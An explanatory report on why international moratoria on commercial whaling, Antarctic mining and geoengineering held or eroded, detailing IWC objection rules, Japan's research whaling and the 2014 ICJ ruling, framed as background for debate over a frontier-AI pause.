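# What made moratoria on whaling, Antarctic mining and geoengineering hold or erode, and what that implies for a pause on frontier AI

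## What are the three cases, and when does a moratorium count as holding?

A moratorium is an agreed halt to an activity, with or without a set end, that the parties could in principle lift. Some international moratoria have lasted for decades, some have been weakened because some activity continued despite them, and some never had much effect. Three well-known examples are the halt to commercial whaling that governments voted for in 1982, the 1991 ban on mining in Antarctica, and a 2010 decision against geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale.

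Advocates of a pause on frontier AI (a halt to, or a cap on, the development of AI models stronger than today's best) look to such cases for evidence that rival governments can agree to refrain from an activity for a long time. Critics point to the loopholes and withdrawals in the same cases, and suspect that bans last only where few people wanted the activity anyway. Three cases cannot prove a general rule either way, because they differ in cost, demand, politics and legal design, so several explanations will fit them equally well.

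### The three cases

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits for the members of the 1946 whaling convention, and each member government has one vote. In 1982 it set the limits for all commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season on the coasts (IWC, *Amendments to the Schedule*). The Schedule, which contains the convention's rules on seasons, species and catch limits, is part of the treaty, so the zero limit legally binds all members except those that formally opted out. States that never joined or have left, such as Canada, are free to hunt.

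The ban on Antarctic mining is Article 7 of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, known as the Madrid Protocol. It prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research" and binds every party. The treaty's Consultative Parties, the states with decision-making rights, adopted the protocol on October 4, 1991. It came into force on January 14, 1998, after every state that was a Consultative Party in 1991 had ratified it. According to the Australian Antarctic Program, the ban has no end date, but from 2048 any Consultative Party may ask for a conference to review the protocol. The program says it is a common misconception that the ban lasts 50 years.

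The geoengineering case is looser because it combines a rule with a string of cancelled experiments that are only weakly linked to it. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty on the protection of species and habitats, adopted the rule in October 2010 as part of decision X/33. The text, which is in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, covers both solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth) and drawing carbon out of the air on a large scale. The members "invite" governments to ensure that no such activity that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. Because this is only an invitation, the decision is not legally binding, though many people call it a moratorium. The ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, reports that members reaffirmed the decision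 by consensus in 2024 and urged governments to carry it out.

### The legal terms

A *treaty* is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. The bodies that run treaties can make *binding* or *non-binding* decisions, and the International Whaling Commission (IWC) makes both. A three-fourths majority can change the Schedule, and the change has legal force. A simple majority can pass a resolution, which is only a recommendation. In the IWC's *Resolution 1998-1* (1998), members complained that Norway had raised its whaling quota again, despite resolutions in 1995, 1996 and 1997 calling on it to stop whaling immediately. Over those years, Norway's commercial catch rose from 218 minke whales to 625, according to the IWC's catch records.

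Norway could do this lawfully because it had lodged an *objection*, a member's formal notice that it will stay in the treaty but not be bound by a new rule. Article V of the whaling convention (Overheid.nl, *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst*, 1946) sets out the procedure. Governments have ninety days from the commission's notice of a change to object. If one does, the change is delayed for everyone by at least another ninety days, during which other governments can also object. The change then binds all members except the objectors, who stay exempt until they withdraw their objections.

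A *reservation* has much the same effect, but a state makes it when joining a treaty, to exclude a rule from what it accepts. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992 and later rejoined with a reservation to the zero limit. Whether it could rejoin on those terms was the major item of one morning's debate at the International Whaling Commission's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002), as it had been at the two previous annual meetings. Article 24 of the Madrid Protocol prohibits reservations.

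*Withdrawal* means leaving a treaty, usually after a notice period. A member of the whaling convention that gives notice by January 1 leaves on June 30 of the same year, as Japan did in 2019. Leaving the Madrid Protocol is far harder, since a member can withdraw only if a review conference has agreed a change and that change has not taken effect within three years.

An *exemption* is a class of activity that the rule allows. All three rules exempt research, but on different terms. Under the whaling convention, a government may permit its own nationals to kill whales for science, and it sets the number and the conditions as it "thinks fit". Antarctic research is subject to environmental assessment, and if a project is likely to have more than a minor or transitory impact, the draft assessment goes to all the other parties for comment before work starts. The geoengineering decision allows only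 small-scale studies in a controlled setting that are needed to gather specific data and have been thoroughly assessed beforehand. The IWC also allows indigenous communities to hunt for their own needs, under separate quotas.

Two kinds of time limit are easily confused. A *review clause* sets a date or procedure for reconsidering a rule, which stays in force unless somebody changes it. A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a set date unless the parties renew it. The whaling Schedule contains both. The zero catch limit came with a review clause, which required the International Whaling Commission to assess the limit's effect on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and "consider" other limits. The limit stayed in force after that date. The commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (2014), a circular to governments, records that the 2014 meeting also left it unchanged. Raising the limit would take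 a three-fourths majority, as would any other change to the Schedule.

Quotas for indigenous hunts, by contrast, cover specific years. The quota for bowhead whales in the Bering, Chukchi and Beaufort Seas allowed hunters to land up to 392 animals between 2019 and 2025. When the 2002 annual meeting failed to agree on new bowhead limits, the members needed that special meeting in Cambridge, mainly to set them. They have since loosened the rules so that, from 2026, such quotas can be renewed automatically every six years if, among other conditions, the commission's scientists advise that this will not harm the stock.

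The geoengineering decision has neither kind of clause. It is meant to last until the science is good enough, and the text does not name anyone to judge when that is.

That leaves *verification*, the means of finding out whether other parties comply, and *enforcement*, the penalties that a treaty body or individual states impose on those who break or leave a rule. In whaling, governments largely check on themselves. They report the infractions their own inspectors find and prosecute their own whalers. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says that Norway stopped requiring its "blue box" monitoring devices on whaling vessels in 2023. In Antarctica, any Consultative Party can send observers to inspect another's stations, ships and records, and the reports become public. If two parties cannot settle a dispute over the mining ban, or agree on how to settle it, within a year,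 either can take it to arbitration, or to the International Court of Justice if both have accepted that court. For geoengineering there are only voluntary reports. The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity asked members in 2013 and again in 2015 what they had done about the decision, and five answered: Estonia, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Bolivia. In a later decision, the members noted that "very few Parties" had replied.

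| | Commercial whaling | Antarctic mining | Geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding change to a treaty's Schedule (1982) | Binding treaty article (1991) | Non-binding decision (2010) |
| Exemptions | Research under national permits; indigenous hunts under quota | Scientific research | Small-scale research in a controlled setting |
| Exit rights | Objection; withdrawal at about six months' notice; Iceland's disputed reservation | No reservations; withdrawal only if an agreed change stalls | None needed |
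| Review date | By 1990; no end date | On request from 2048; no end date | No date; lasts until the science is adequate |
| Verification | Mostly governments' reports on their own whalers | Inspection by other parties; annual reports | Voluntary reports |
| Enforcement | Each government prosecutes its own whalers | National law; arbitration or court for disputes | None |

### Three tests of holding

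Whether a moratorium has held depends on the test. The simplest test is whether the rule is still formally in force. A harder one is whether the parties obey it. The hardest is whether the rule changes what would otherwise have happened, which is its *counterfactual effect*. This effect can only be inferred, because nobody can observe the world without the rule. In each of these cases, the three tests give different answers.

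The whaling ban is still formally in place. Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reported that Antigua and Barbuda and several co-sponsors tried to revive commercial whaling in October 2026, but their draft resolution was withdrawn on the last day of the meeting. Yet commercial hunts continue. In 2022, according to IWC figures, Norway took 581 whales, Japan 270 and Iceland 148, a total of 999.

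Legal compliance is a poor test of whether a moratorium holds, because the purpose of a moratorium is to stop the activity. In legal terms, compliance with the whaling ban in 2022 looks close to perfect. Norway had objected to the ban, Iceland had a reservation and Japan had left the International Whaling Commission, so each could argue that it was not breaking any rule that bound it. The ban still failed to stop whaling, because it let the countries keenest to whale continue.

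The ban may still have made a large difference. In the 1985/86 season, Soviet and Japanese fleets killed 4,969 minke whales in the Antarctic under their objections to the ban. Two years later, the Soviet fleet no longer appeared in the IWC's list, and Japan caught 273 minkes in the Antarctic under a research permit. Norway killed about 2,000 minkes a year before the moratorium, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Its highest catch since then in the IWC's list is 736, in 2014. But the ban did not necessarily cause these declines. Norway sets its own quota, and *Commercial Whaling Opposition*, from the campaign group IFAW, puts the recent catch at less than half of it. Norway does not accept the international limit, so that limit can hardly be the direct reason its whalers leave so much of their own quota unused. Weak demand or high costs would explain it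 better.

In Antarctica, by contrast, the mining ban is in force and no state is known to have opened a mine, but no state had opened one before the ban was adopted in 1991 either. If mining there would lose money, the ban has not yet required governments to give anything up, and its counterfactual effect so far could be close to zero. Governments did spend years negotiating a separate convention to regulate Antarctic mining, which they adopted in 1988. This shows that they took future mining seriously, but not that anyone would have started by now.

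In the geoengineering case, an activity stopped, but not because of a binding ban. The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was a Harvard project to study how plumes of fine particles behave in the stratosphere, to help researchers understand solar geoengineering. In August 2023 the researchers told the project's advisory committee that they had suspended work, and the lead scientist, Frank Keutsch, later abandoned the experiment. *An Update on SCoPEx* (Shaw and Stock), the university's own announcement, cites no legal prohibition. The 2010 decision may not have been meant to cover experiments this small, since Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2019), reads it as generally excluding the smallest ones. The decision could still have helped opponents by giving them something official to cite, but that is a much weaker effect than a ban that governments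 obey.

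## Why has the whaling ban stayed in force while three countries kept whaling?

Under the 1946 whaling convention, a catch limit is very hard to change once the members have set it, but a member can easily opt out of a new one. The limit for commercial whaling has therefore stayed at zero for forty years, but Norway opted out and never had a legal duty to stop. Iceland had missed its chance to opt out and Japan had given up its opt-out, so they found other ways to keep whaling. The members also promised in 1982 to reconsider the ban by 1990, and whalers and their opponents still disagree about whether the members kept that promise.

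### What the members agreed in 1982

The ban is a single paragraph in a longer set of rules. Paragraph 10 of the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) divides whale stocks into three classes by comparing each stock's size with the size that produces its "maximum sustainable yield", the largest catch that the stock can replace year after year. Commercial whalers may take up to 90 percent of that yield from a stock at or above that size, less from a stock up to 10 percent below it, and nothing from a stock further below.

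In 1982 the members added paragraph 10(e), which overrides those rules but leaves them in the text. Under 10(e), commercial catch limits for all stocks "shall be zero" for the 1985/86 season "and thereafter", "notwithstanding" the rest of paragraph 10.

The word "thereafter" means that the ban has no end date, but people have misunderstood this from the start. In July 1985 a British member of parliament, David Clark, asked whether the government would support moves to postpone the zero limits "from 1990 to 1999", as if they applied to a fixed period. According to Hansard (1985), the record of British parliamentary debates, the minister replied that the limits were "of indefinite duration". Legal Planet's *Japan Quitting the International Whaling Commission* (2018), a post on an environmental law blog, repeats the mistake by describing a ten-year moratorium that the members voted to extend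 in 1990. In fact the limit would have stayed at zero without a vote.

The review did have a deadline of 1990. The text commits the members to study the ban's effects and discuss other catch limits, but not to raise the limit, even if scientists find that some stocks could sustain hunting.

### How a limit changes, and whom it binds

Article III of the *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Centre for International Law, 1946) allows changes to the Schedule only if three-quarters of the members who vote approve. If all 89 current members voted, 23 of them could block any change.

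Lifting the ban requires a three-quarters majority, but some press reports give the threshold as two-thirds, including Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*, a short article on the commission's 2006 meeting. The error makes the ban look easier to lift than it is. Against 32 opponents, supporters of a change would need 64 votes under a two-thirds rule, but they need 96 under the three-quarters rule, which is more than the commission has members.

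The convention's other safeguard is the objection, which exempts a government from a decision only if lodged within about ninety days. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected after the 1982 vote. The zero limit took legal effect for everyone else on February 3, 1983. Peru withdrew its objection that July, and Japan withdrew its own in stages between May 1987 and April 1988, under pressure from the United States. Norway and Russia, which took over the Soviet membership, have kept theirs.

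This arrangement probably made the ban easier to adopt. Its supporters needed three-quarters of the votes but not the consent of any whaling country, and the whaling countries that lost could object instead of leaving. But because they could object, the ban did not bind some of the countries it was mainly aimed at.

### Three ways out

Norway took the simplest route. It voted against the ban, objected before the deadline and killed 752 minke whales under its objection in 1986 and 1987. It then halted its commercial hunt when the United States threatened sanctions, and caught a few minkes each year under research permits. In 1993 it resumed commercial whaling under the same objection, which was still in force. It caught 157 whales that first season, according to *Frozen in Time* (Altherr, O'Connell and colleagues, 2016), a report for three animal protection groups.

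Norway relies on two objections. According to the International Whaling Commission, it also objected in 1985 when members classified northeastern Atlantic minke whales as a depleted stock, which would have barred commercial hunting of them even without paragraph 10(e). The latest resolution Altherr and colleagues could find asking Norway to stop whaling was from 2001.

Iceland did not object in 1982, so the zero limit applied to it. It killed 362 whales under research permits from 1986 to 1989 and left the convention on June 30, 1992. That year it joined Norway, Greenland and the Faroe Islands in founding a rival body, the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission. Altherr and colleagues believe the founders hoped to use it to get around the ban, but it never replaced the International Whaling Commission.

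Iceland then tried twice to rejoin with a reservation to paragraph 10(e) and failed. The members readmitted it with the reservation in October 2002, though many of them disputed the decision. Their complaint was understandable, because Iceland had missed the deadline for objecting by almost twenty years and, by leaving and returning, gained much the same freedom as a country that had met it. Eighteen governments, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, formally objected to the reservation, but Iceland used it anyway.

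The reservation came with conditions, which the Schedule reproduces in a footnote. Iceland promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that "while progress is being made" in the commission's talks on an inspection scheme for future whaling. The members abandoned those talks in 2006, and that year Iceland killed seven fin whales and one minke whale in its first commercial hunt since the ban.

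Japan stayed in the commission for three decades after dropping its objection, and hunted under research permits throughout. In September 2018 the members rejected its latest proposal to reopen commercial whaling. On December 26 the government confirmed that it was leaving (Mongabay, 2018), just in time to be out by the following summer. Any other member could have left on the same day by giving notice within a month of receiving a copy of Japan's, but Norway and Iceland stayed.

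Japan caught fewer whales after it left the commission. Its whalers killed 640 whales in the 2018 coastal and North Pacific hunts and the Antarctic season that followed. In 2020, Japan's first full year outside the commission, they killed 307. Japan had ended its Antarctic hunt, which relied on research permits under the convention, and limited its whaling to its own waters.

The International Whaling Commission's *List of catches since the moratorium came into place* labels every hunt by its legal basis. Adding up the yearly entries in that list and its later update gives these totals from the 1985/86 season through 2022:

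| Country | Under objection | Under research permit | Under reservation | After leaving the IWC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 5,519 | 17,637 | – | 1,136 | 24,292 |
| Norway | 16,127 | 289 | – | – | 16,416 |
| Soviet Union | 6,056 | – | – | – | 6,056 |
| Iceland | – | 562 | 1,454 | – | 2,016 |
| South Korea | – | 69 | – | – | 69 |
| **Total** | **27,702** | **18,557** | **1,454** | **1,136** | **48,849** |

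The figures include whales that hunters killed but lost at sea, and leave out indigenous hunts, illegal catches and whales that drowned in fishing nets. Catches under objections make up 57 percent of the total, and catches under research permits make up 38 percent. Iceland's reservation and Japan's withdrawal, the two exits that caused the loudest disputes, together account for about 5 percent.

Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union killed 12,327 of the whales in the objection column by the end of 1987. Norway killed all the whales in that column since then. Russia has the same legal freedom as Norway but does not use it for commercial whaling, according to Mongabay (2019). So the right to object cannot explain by itself why a country goes on whaling, because the country also has to want to.

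*End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency and four other campaign groups, reports that in 2023 Norway killed 507 minke whales out of a quota of 1,000, Japan killed 294 whales and Iceland killed 24. For 2024, Norway raised its quota to 1,157, and Japan added 59 fin whales to its permitted catch, a species its whalers had not hunted since 2011. Iceland allowed a catch of 128 fin whales, but its whalers had not gone out by late August 2024. Kämmerer (2026), in *Die Internationale Walfangkommission (IWC)*, a background article for the German campaign group Pro Wildlife, still counted three whaling countries in August 2026.

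### What became of the promised review

The commission's scientists designed a formula, the Revised Management Procedure, that calculates a catch limit from past catches and an estimate of the current number of whales. Its strictness depends on the tuning level, which is the share of the original, unhunted population that would remain after a century of whaling under the formula. A lower level allows larger catches, and Norway and other whaling countries wanted 0.66, or 66 percent. According to Altherr and colleagues, the commission's members chose 0.72 in 1991, then accepted the complete formula in 1994 and said that nobody should modify it.

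But the International Whaling Commission did not use the formula. In its annual report for 1999, it explained that it had endorsed the formula but would not consider any catch limit above zero until it had settled other matters, above all a system of inspectors and observers. The concern was reasonable, because a catch limit depends on accurate catch reports, and whalers had hidden many of their catches in the past. Under the existing rules, the government of the whaling country appoints and pays the inspectors on its own factory ships.

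The talks on an inspection scheme ran for twelve years. At a meeting in Borgholm, Sweden, negotiators went through a package that included DNA registers to trace whale meat, a committee to review compliance and a formula for sharing the costs. A more important element listed by the International Whaling Commission was a link between the scheme and the lifting of paragraph 10(e), on condition that all whaling took place under the new rules.

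Altherr and colleagues put most of the blame for the collapse on the whaling countries. Conservation-minded members wanted independent international observers on every whaling vessel. Norway insisted on using its own national inspectors, with the commission's observers on only some vessels. It also wanted to deny those observers access to the ships' communications and the right to report violations as they happened. The two sides also disagreed about who should pay. Sidney Holt, a fisheries scientist and longtime critic of whaling, wrote on the website Ocean Sentry that the formula had gone unused for "essentially political reasons", because the members could not agree on how to ensure compliance.

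Supporters of whaling give a different account. SeafoodSource, a trade news site, reports that the scientists had asked since 1992 for permission to propose quotas for some stocks, and that the full commission, dominated by opponents of whaling, refused. IWMC, a group that favors the use of wildlife, complains that the members kept the ban whether or not it had a scientific basis.

Both accounts come from interested parties, and both may be right, because neither side had much to gain from a deal and each may well have preferred deadlock. Norway could already hunt as it liked under its objection, so the scheme would have brought it foreign observers and probably lower quotas. Opponents of whaling already had a catch limit of zero, which would stay in force unless the talks succeeded.

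Norway and Iceland used the formula but chose their own settings. Norway set its quotas at the agreed level of 0.72 until 2000. In 2001, keeping that level would have lowered the quota because whalers had killed a high proportion of females, so officials switched to 0.66. They later lowered it to 0.62 and, by 2006, to 0.60. Norway's quota rose from 655 whales in 2000 to 1,286 in 2010, but its catch hardly changed, going from 487 to 468. Iceland also used 0.60 for its fin whales and first adopted 0.72 in 2024.

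Political attempts to reopen the question did no better than the inspection talks. Herro reports that in June 2006, just as those talks were ending, supporters of whaling in the commission won a vote, 33 to 32, declaring the ban "no longer necessary". This was a resolution, so it had no legal effect. Changing the limit itself would have required 49 of the 65 votes cast.

In 2010 negotiators worked on a compromise that would have set catch limits for an interim period. A paper by the International Whaling Commission (2010) lists two points on which they could not reach consensus: the table of catch limits and international trade in whale products. The disputes over catch limits included whether Antarctic catches should start lower and keep falling, and what to do about stocks for which the agreed scientific procedures had not yet produced advice. The members did not adopt the compromise.

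Japan's 2018 package lost by 41 votes to 27, according to the Earth Island Institute, a campaign group. Russia and South Korea were among those that abstained. Support for whaling had fallen from just over half of the votes cast in 2006 to 40 percent in 2018.

The latest attempt was a resolution that Antigua and Barbuda brought to the commission's meeting in Hobart, Australia, in the fall of 2026, with Palau, St. Kitts and Nevis, St. Lucia and Togo as co-sponsors. It called for talks on the "sustainable use" of whales and suggested a route back to commercial hunting. Elizabeth Claire Alberts, who covered the meeting for Mongabay, reports that Grenada, which had not sponsored the text, withdrew it. *IWC70*, a press release from the Swiss marine conservation group OceanCare, attributes the withdrawal to massive opposition from other members. It adds that Antigua and Barbuda then tried and failed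 to block the commission's budget. Since there was no vote, nobody knows how much support the resolution had. Even if it had passed, the catch limit would have stayed at zero.

### Did the broken promise matter, or the voting bar?

People who sympathize with the whaling countries say that the members broke their word. The ban was supposed to last until scientists had established how many whales there were, but the members kept the limit at zero even after scientists had done this and found that some stocks were large. On this view, the whaling countries left because they had been cheated. Firstpost, an Indian news site, says Japan left because the ban was only meant to last until whale numbers could support a hunt.

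Members of the International Whaling Commission would not make even small concessions. Year after year Japan asked for 50 minke whales for its coastal whaling towns, and the Commission records that members refused again in 1999. Japanese whalers killed 539 minkes under research permits that same year, so the number of whales at stake can hardly explain the refusal. The convention requires changes to the Schedule to be "based on scientific findings". On its face, that requirement applies only to changes, so members do not need a scientific reason to leave a limit as it is, although a permanent ban on hunting abundant stocks looks odd under such a rule.

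The dates only partly fit this story. Norway objected in 1982, eight years before the review was due, so a broken promise cannot have been its reason. Iceland's departure fits better, because the country left after the 1990 deadline had passed without new limits. To leave in June 1992, Iceland had to give notice by January 1, before that year's meeting, so SeafoodSource is wrong to suggest that it left over refusals that began in 1992. Japan did not leave until almost three decades after the deadline.

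All three countries fit a simpler pattern. Each remained a member while it had a legal way to hunt as one, and the two that left did so when that way closed or narrowed. Norway has always had its objection and has never left. Iceland had no objection and gave notice soon after ending its research hunt. Japan had research permits and withdrew some years after the International Court of Justice ruled against its Antarctic program in 2014. Frustration with the review may have determined when they left, particularly for Japan, but it did not start the whaling, because Iceland and Japan had both hunted under the ban before leaving.

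Supporters of the ban credit its survival to the rule that changing catch limits requires a three-quarters majority. Their best evidence is the 2006 vote, which the whaling side won by 33 to 32. If a simple majority could change catch limits, that side might have ended the ban that year, although some governments might have voted differently if the result had been binding. The 2006 vote is also the only one of its kind. In 2018 the whaling side lost outright, so the ban would have survived even under a simple-majority rule.

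The three-quarters rule may have mattered more by making it pointless to recruit new members. Any country can join the commission by sending a notification, whether or not it has a coast, and membership has grown from 14 in 1972 to 89. The Earth Island Institute accuses Japan of bribing governments to attend and vote for whaling. The Environmental Investigation Agency says that at a meeting in Morocco in July 2024, African governments behind on their commission dues asked Japan to help pay them so that they could vote again. A few such votes could have decided the fate of the ban under a simple majority, but the three-quarters rule requires the whaling side to find three votes for every opponent.

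The same rule also frustrates the opponents of whaling. Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay have sought a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since the late 1990s, which also requires a change to the Schedule. The proposal failed by a single vote in 2024 (Kämmerer, *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026*, 2026) and by four votes in Hobart. Two supporters of the sanctuary, Finland and Luxembourg, sent no one to the Hobart meeting, according to *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026) in the German newspaper taz. The rule protects whatever is already in the Schedule, which has included a catch limit of zero since 1982.

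For this reason the word "thereafter" in paragraph 10(e) was probably as important as the voting rule. If the ban had instead contained a sunset clause, expiring in 1990 unless three-quarters of the members renewed it, its supporters would have needed that majority every time it came up for renewal. Even in 2018, a good year for them, they had 41 votes out of 68, or 60 percent. That was enough to defeat Japan's proposal comfortably, but not to renew the ban.

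## How did the exemption for scientific whaling work, and what did the World Court change?

The whaling convention let Japan's own government decide what counted as research, and Japan's fleet has killed nearly all the whales taken under research permits since the ban on commercial whaling. In 2014 the World Court (the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states) ruled that Japan's Antarctic program did not qualify for the research exemption. Japan cancelled the program, skipped a season and started a smaller one, but it then killed more whales a year in the Antarctic than it had in the four seasons before the ruling.

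### What Article VIII allows

Article VIII of the 1946 convention exempts whaling done under a government's "special permit" from all the convention's other rules, provided that the whaling is "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the permit's terms itself, but it must report each permit to the International Whaling Commission at once and send in the scientific results at least once a year.

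The article also requires whalers to process the whales "so far as practicable", and the government decides what happens to the proceeds. Selling the meat therefore doesn't break the rules, as even Australia accepted when it took Japan to court. But a research hunt then supplies the same market as a commercial one, and a larger sample brings in more money.

This exemption is self-judged, meaning that the party that wants to use it also decides whether it qualifies. Owada (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada*, recalls that a delegate in 1946 proposed requiring governments to consult the commission before issuing permits. The conference did not adopt the proposal.

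Since 1979, the commission's members have required governments to show proposed permits to its Scientific Committee, most of whose members are scientists nominated by governments. The committee can comment but cannot block a permit, and when its members disagree, it generally avoids adopting the majority's view. Sixty-three participants refused in 2005 to review Japan's plan for a new Antarctic program because the committee had not finished judging the old one. Japan issued the permits that November.

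### Japan's research programs

Japan's first Antarctic program, JARPA, began in 1987/88, the first season in which the zero limit bound Japan. It mainly aimed to estimate the population and natural death rate of Antarctic minke whales, to help the commission carry out the review it had promised by 1990. Japan first proposed killing 825 minkes and 50 sperm whales a year. It dropped the sperm whales and cut the number of minkes to 300, then raised it to 400 in 1995/96.

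JARPA II replaced JARPA in 2005/06 and had broader aims. It was meant to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition between whale species, track changes in whale stocks and improve how the commission managed minkes. One idea behind it was that minkes had more krill to eat because earlier whalers had killed so many large whales, and that minkes might decline as the large whales recovered. Japan said it needed 850 minkes, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year to study this.

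The catches below are sums of the yearly entries in the International Whaling Commission's list. The last program, NEWREP-A, came after the court's ruling.

| Antarctic program | Seasons | Planned catch per year | Whales killed | Average per season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JARPA | 1987/88–2004/05 | 300 minkes, later 400 | 6,816 | 379 |
| JARPA II | 2005/06–2013/14 | 850 minkes, 50 fin whales, 50 humpbacks | 3,911 | 435 |
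| NEWREP-A | 2015/16–2018/19 | 333 minkes | 1,337 | 334 |

Japan ran separate programs in the North Pacific from 1994. At first it wanted to find out how many distinct minke stocks lived there, and from 2000 it also studied what whales eat, including fish that Japanese crews catch. Its whalers took 21 minkes in 1994, added Bryde's and sperm whales in 2000, and by 2004 were also killing about 100 sei whales a year. In all, they killed 5,573 whales there.

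Critics say the research was an excuse to keep whaling. Australia quoted a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the government's goal was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan replied that Australia had taken such remarks out of context. Supporters of the ban had justified it by a lack of data on whale stocks, and the ban's text called for a review based on "the best scientific advice". Japan said it had therefore set out to collect the data. Its ships also followed routes planned in advance and picked whales from each school at random, whereas commercial whalers would go for the largest. Australia did not argue that the planned catches would harm the stocks.

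Japan's case was weaker on whether the data were needed. Australia pointed out that the formula the commission had accepted in 1994 for setting catch limits did not rely on the kind of data JARPA got from dead whales. Japan disagreed, saying that applying the formula took "a huge amount of scientific data".

The scientific results are also in dispute. Australia said that when the Scientific Committee reviewed JARPA in 2006, it could not conclude that the program had met any of its aims. Japan said that further work on the data led the committee in 2010 to accept an estimate of the minkes' natural death rate. The record for JARPA II is thinner. After the program had killed about 3,600 minkes, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, according to the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither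 dealt with the program's stated aims. Long-term monitoring takes years to produce results, but JARPA II had completed its first six-year phase in 2011.

### The court's test

Australia sued Japan in May 2010 over JARPA II, and New Zealand joined the case to support Australia's reading of the convention. Australia asked the judges to define scientific research by four criteria: clear and achievable objectives, appropriate methods (with killing only as a last resort), peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The judges declined because they thought the criteria described what one expert considered good science, rather than what the treaty's words mean. They also refused to say that researchers may kill whales only when no other method works, and they accepted that JARPA II was, broadly, scientific research.

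Japan still lost, because the exemption covers only whaling "for purposes of" scientific research. The judges asked whether the program's "design and implementation are reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives", not whether the objectives were important or whether officials also hoped to keep the whaling fleet in work. A government may have other motives and may sell the meat to pay for the research, but the research alone must justify the number of whales it kills. Whether a hunt passes this test "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

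This let the judges take Japan's aims as given and check whether its own plan supported its numbers, without having to define science or prove that Japan had lied. Japan had made this easier near the end of the hearings, when it agreed that the test was whether a state's decision was "objectively reasonable".

### Why 850 minkes?

The number of whales that researchers need depends on how small a change they want to detect and how soon. One of Japan's aims was to detect changes in the share of mature female minkes that were pregnant. If that share starts at 90 percent, Japan's plan gives these sample sizes:

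| Yearly fall to detect | Whales per year in a 6-year study | Whales per year in a 12-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

Doubling the length of the study cuts the yearly sample to about an eighth, because the change has twice as long to build up and researchers collect samples in twice as many years. Nobody in court disputed the formula. They argued over why Japan had chosen a six-year study to detect a fall of 1 to 1.5 percent, which required 663 to 1,617 whales a year, when slightly different choices would have meant killing far fewer.

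Japan's plan hardly explained these choices, though it gave some reasons for its choice on one measure, the age at which minkes mature. The choices for the different measures kept leading to a sample of about 850 minkes. Australia argued that Japan had started with that figure and worked backward, and the judges thought the evidence lent support to this. During the case, Japan also changed its explanation for the six-year period. Lars Walløe, the Norwegian scientist Japan called as its expert, described the period as "arbitrary" but thought the minke sample was about the right size.

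The plans for fin whales and humpbacks weakened Japan's case further. Japan used a 12-year period for both species, which kept the samples small, but it still calculated that it needed at least 131 of each a year to measure one of the two things it wanted to know. It planned to take 50 of each. Most fin whales in the region lived north of the research area, and Japan's main ship could not haul the larger ones on board. Yet Japan had justified doubling the minke sample partly by saying it needed to study how the three species compete.

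Japan's whalers then caught far fewer whales than planned. They took no humpbacks, because the commission's chair had asked Japan not to, and only 18 fin whales in seven seasons. The minke catch averaged about 450 a season. Japan blamed a fire on its main ship and sabotage by the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, a group that chases whaling ships at sea. Australia blamed weak demand for whale meat. The judges found no single cause, but they noted that the catch had already dropped to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the sabotage that Japan described.

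Japan told the court that smaller catches could still produce useful results if the research ran longer or accepted less precision. That may well be true, but it weakened the case for a target of 850 minke whales a year. Japan had also never revised its aims or targets to fit the smaller catches.

Money seems to have played a part too. A 2007 paper that Japan gave the court called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the Antarctic program was "necessary to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". Under the court's test, such motives were not enough by themselves to condemn the program. The larger problem was that Japan could not show it had ever studied whether it could kill fewer whales and use nonlethal methods more.

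### The ruling and the dissents

On March 31, 2014, the court ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan's permits for its JARPA II whaling program were not for purposes of scientific research. The hunt was not for subsistence either, so the zero catch limit applied, and the court did not need to decide whether the hunt was commercial. The court found that Japan had also broken a ban on factory ships and the rules of a whale sanctuary around Antarctica. It ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more under the program. By thirteen votes to three, it found that Japan had met its duty to submit its plans for review.

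The ruling was narrow. *Australia v. Japan* (Payne, 2014) explains that it did not affect the North Pacific hunt or prevent Japan from further whaling within the convention's rules. The court said only that it expected Japan to take account of the ruling's reasoning when considering new permits.

The four dissenters were Judges Owada, Abraham, Yusuf and Bennouna. Owada argued that the convention leaves the design of research mainly to the government that issues the permit, and that the Scientific Committee, not a court, should assess the science. He also argued that a court should presume a government is acting in good faith unless conclusive evidence shows otherwise.

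Judge Abraham agreed with the majority that a government is not the final judge of whether its whaling is for research, but he objected to how the majority handled the evidence (*Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham*, 2014). He thought they had made Japan prove that it was in the right, when Australia should have had to prove its accusation. He also saw no obvious mismatch between the program's aims and its methods.

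In his dissenting opinion, Judge Yusuf (2014) found it paradoxical for the court to call the whaling programme scientific research and then say it was not for purposes of research. But he did not defend letting states judge for themselves whether their whaling was scientific. He thought the court should have asked whether killing whales for research still fitted a convention that had moved toward conservation.

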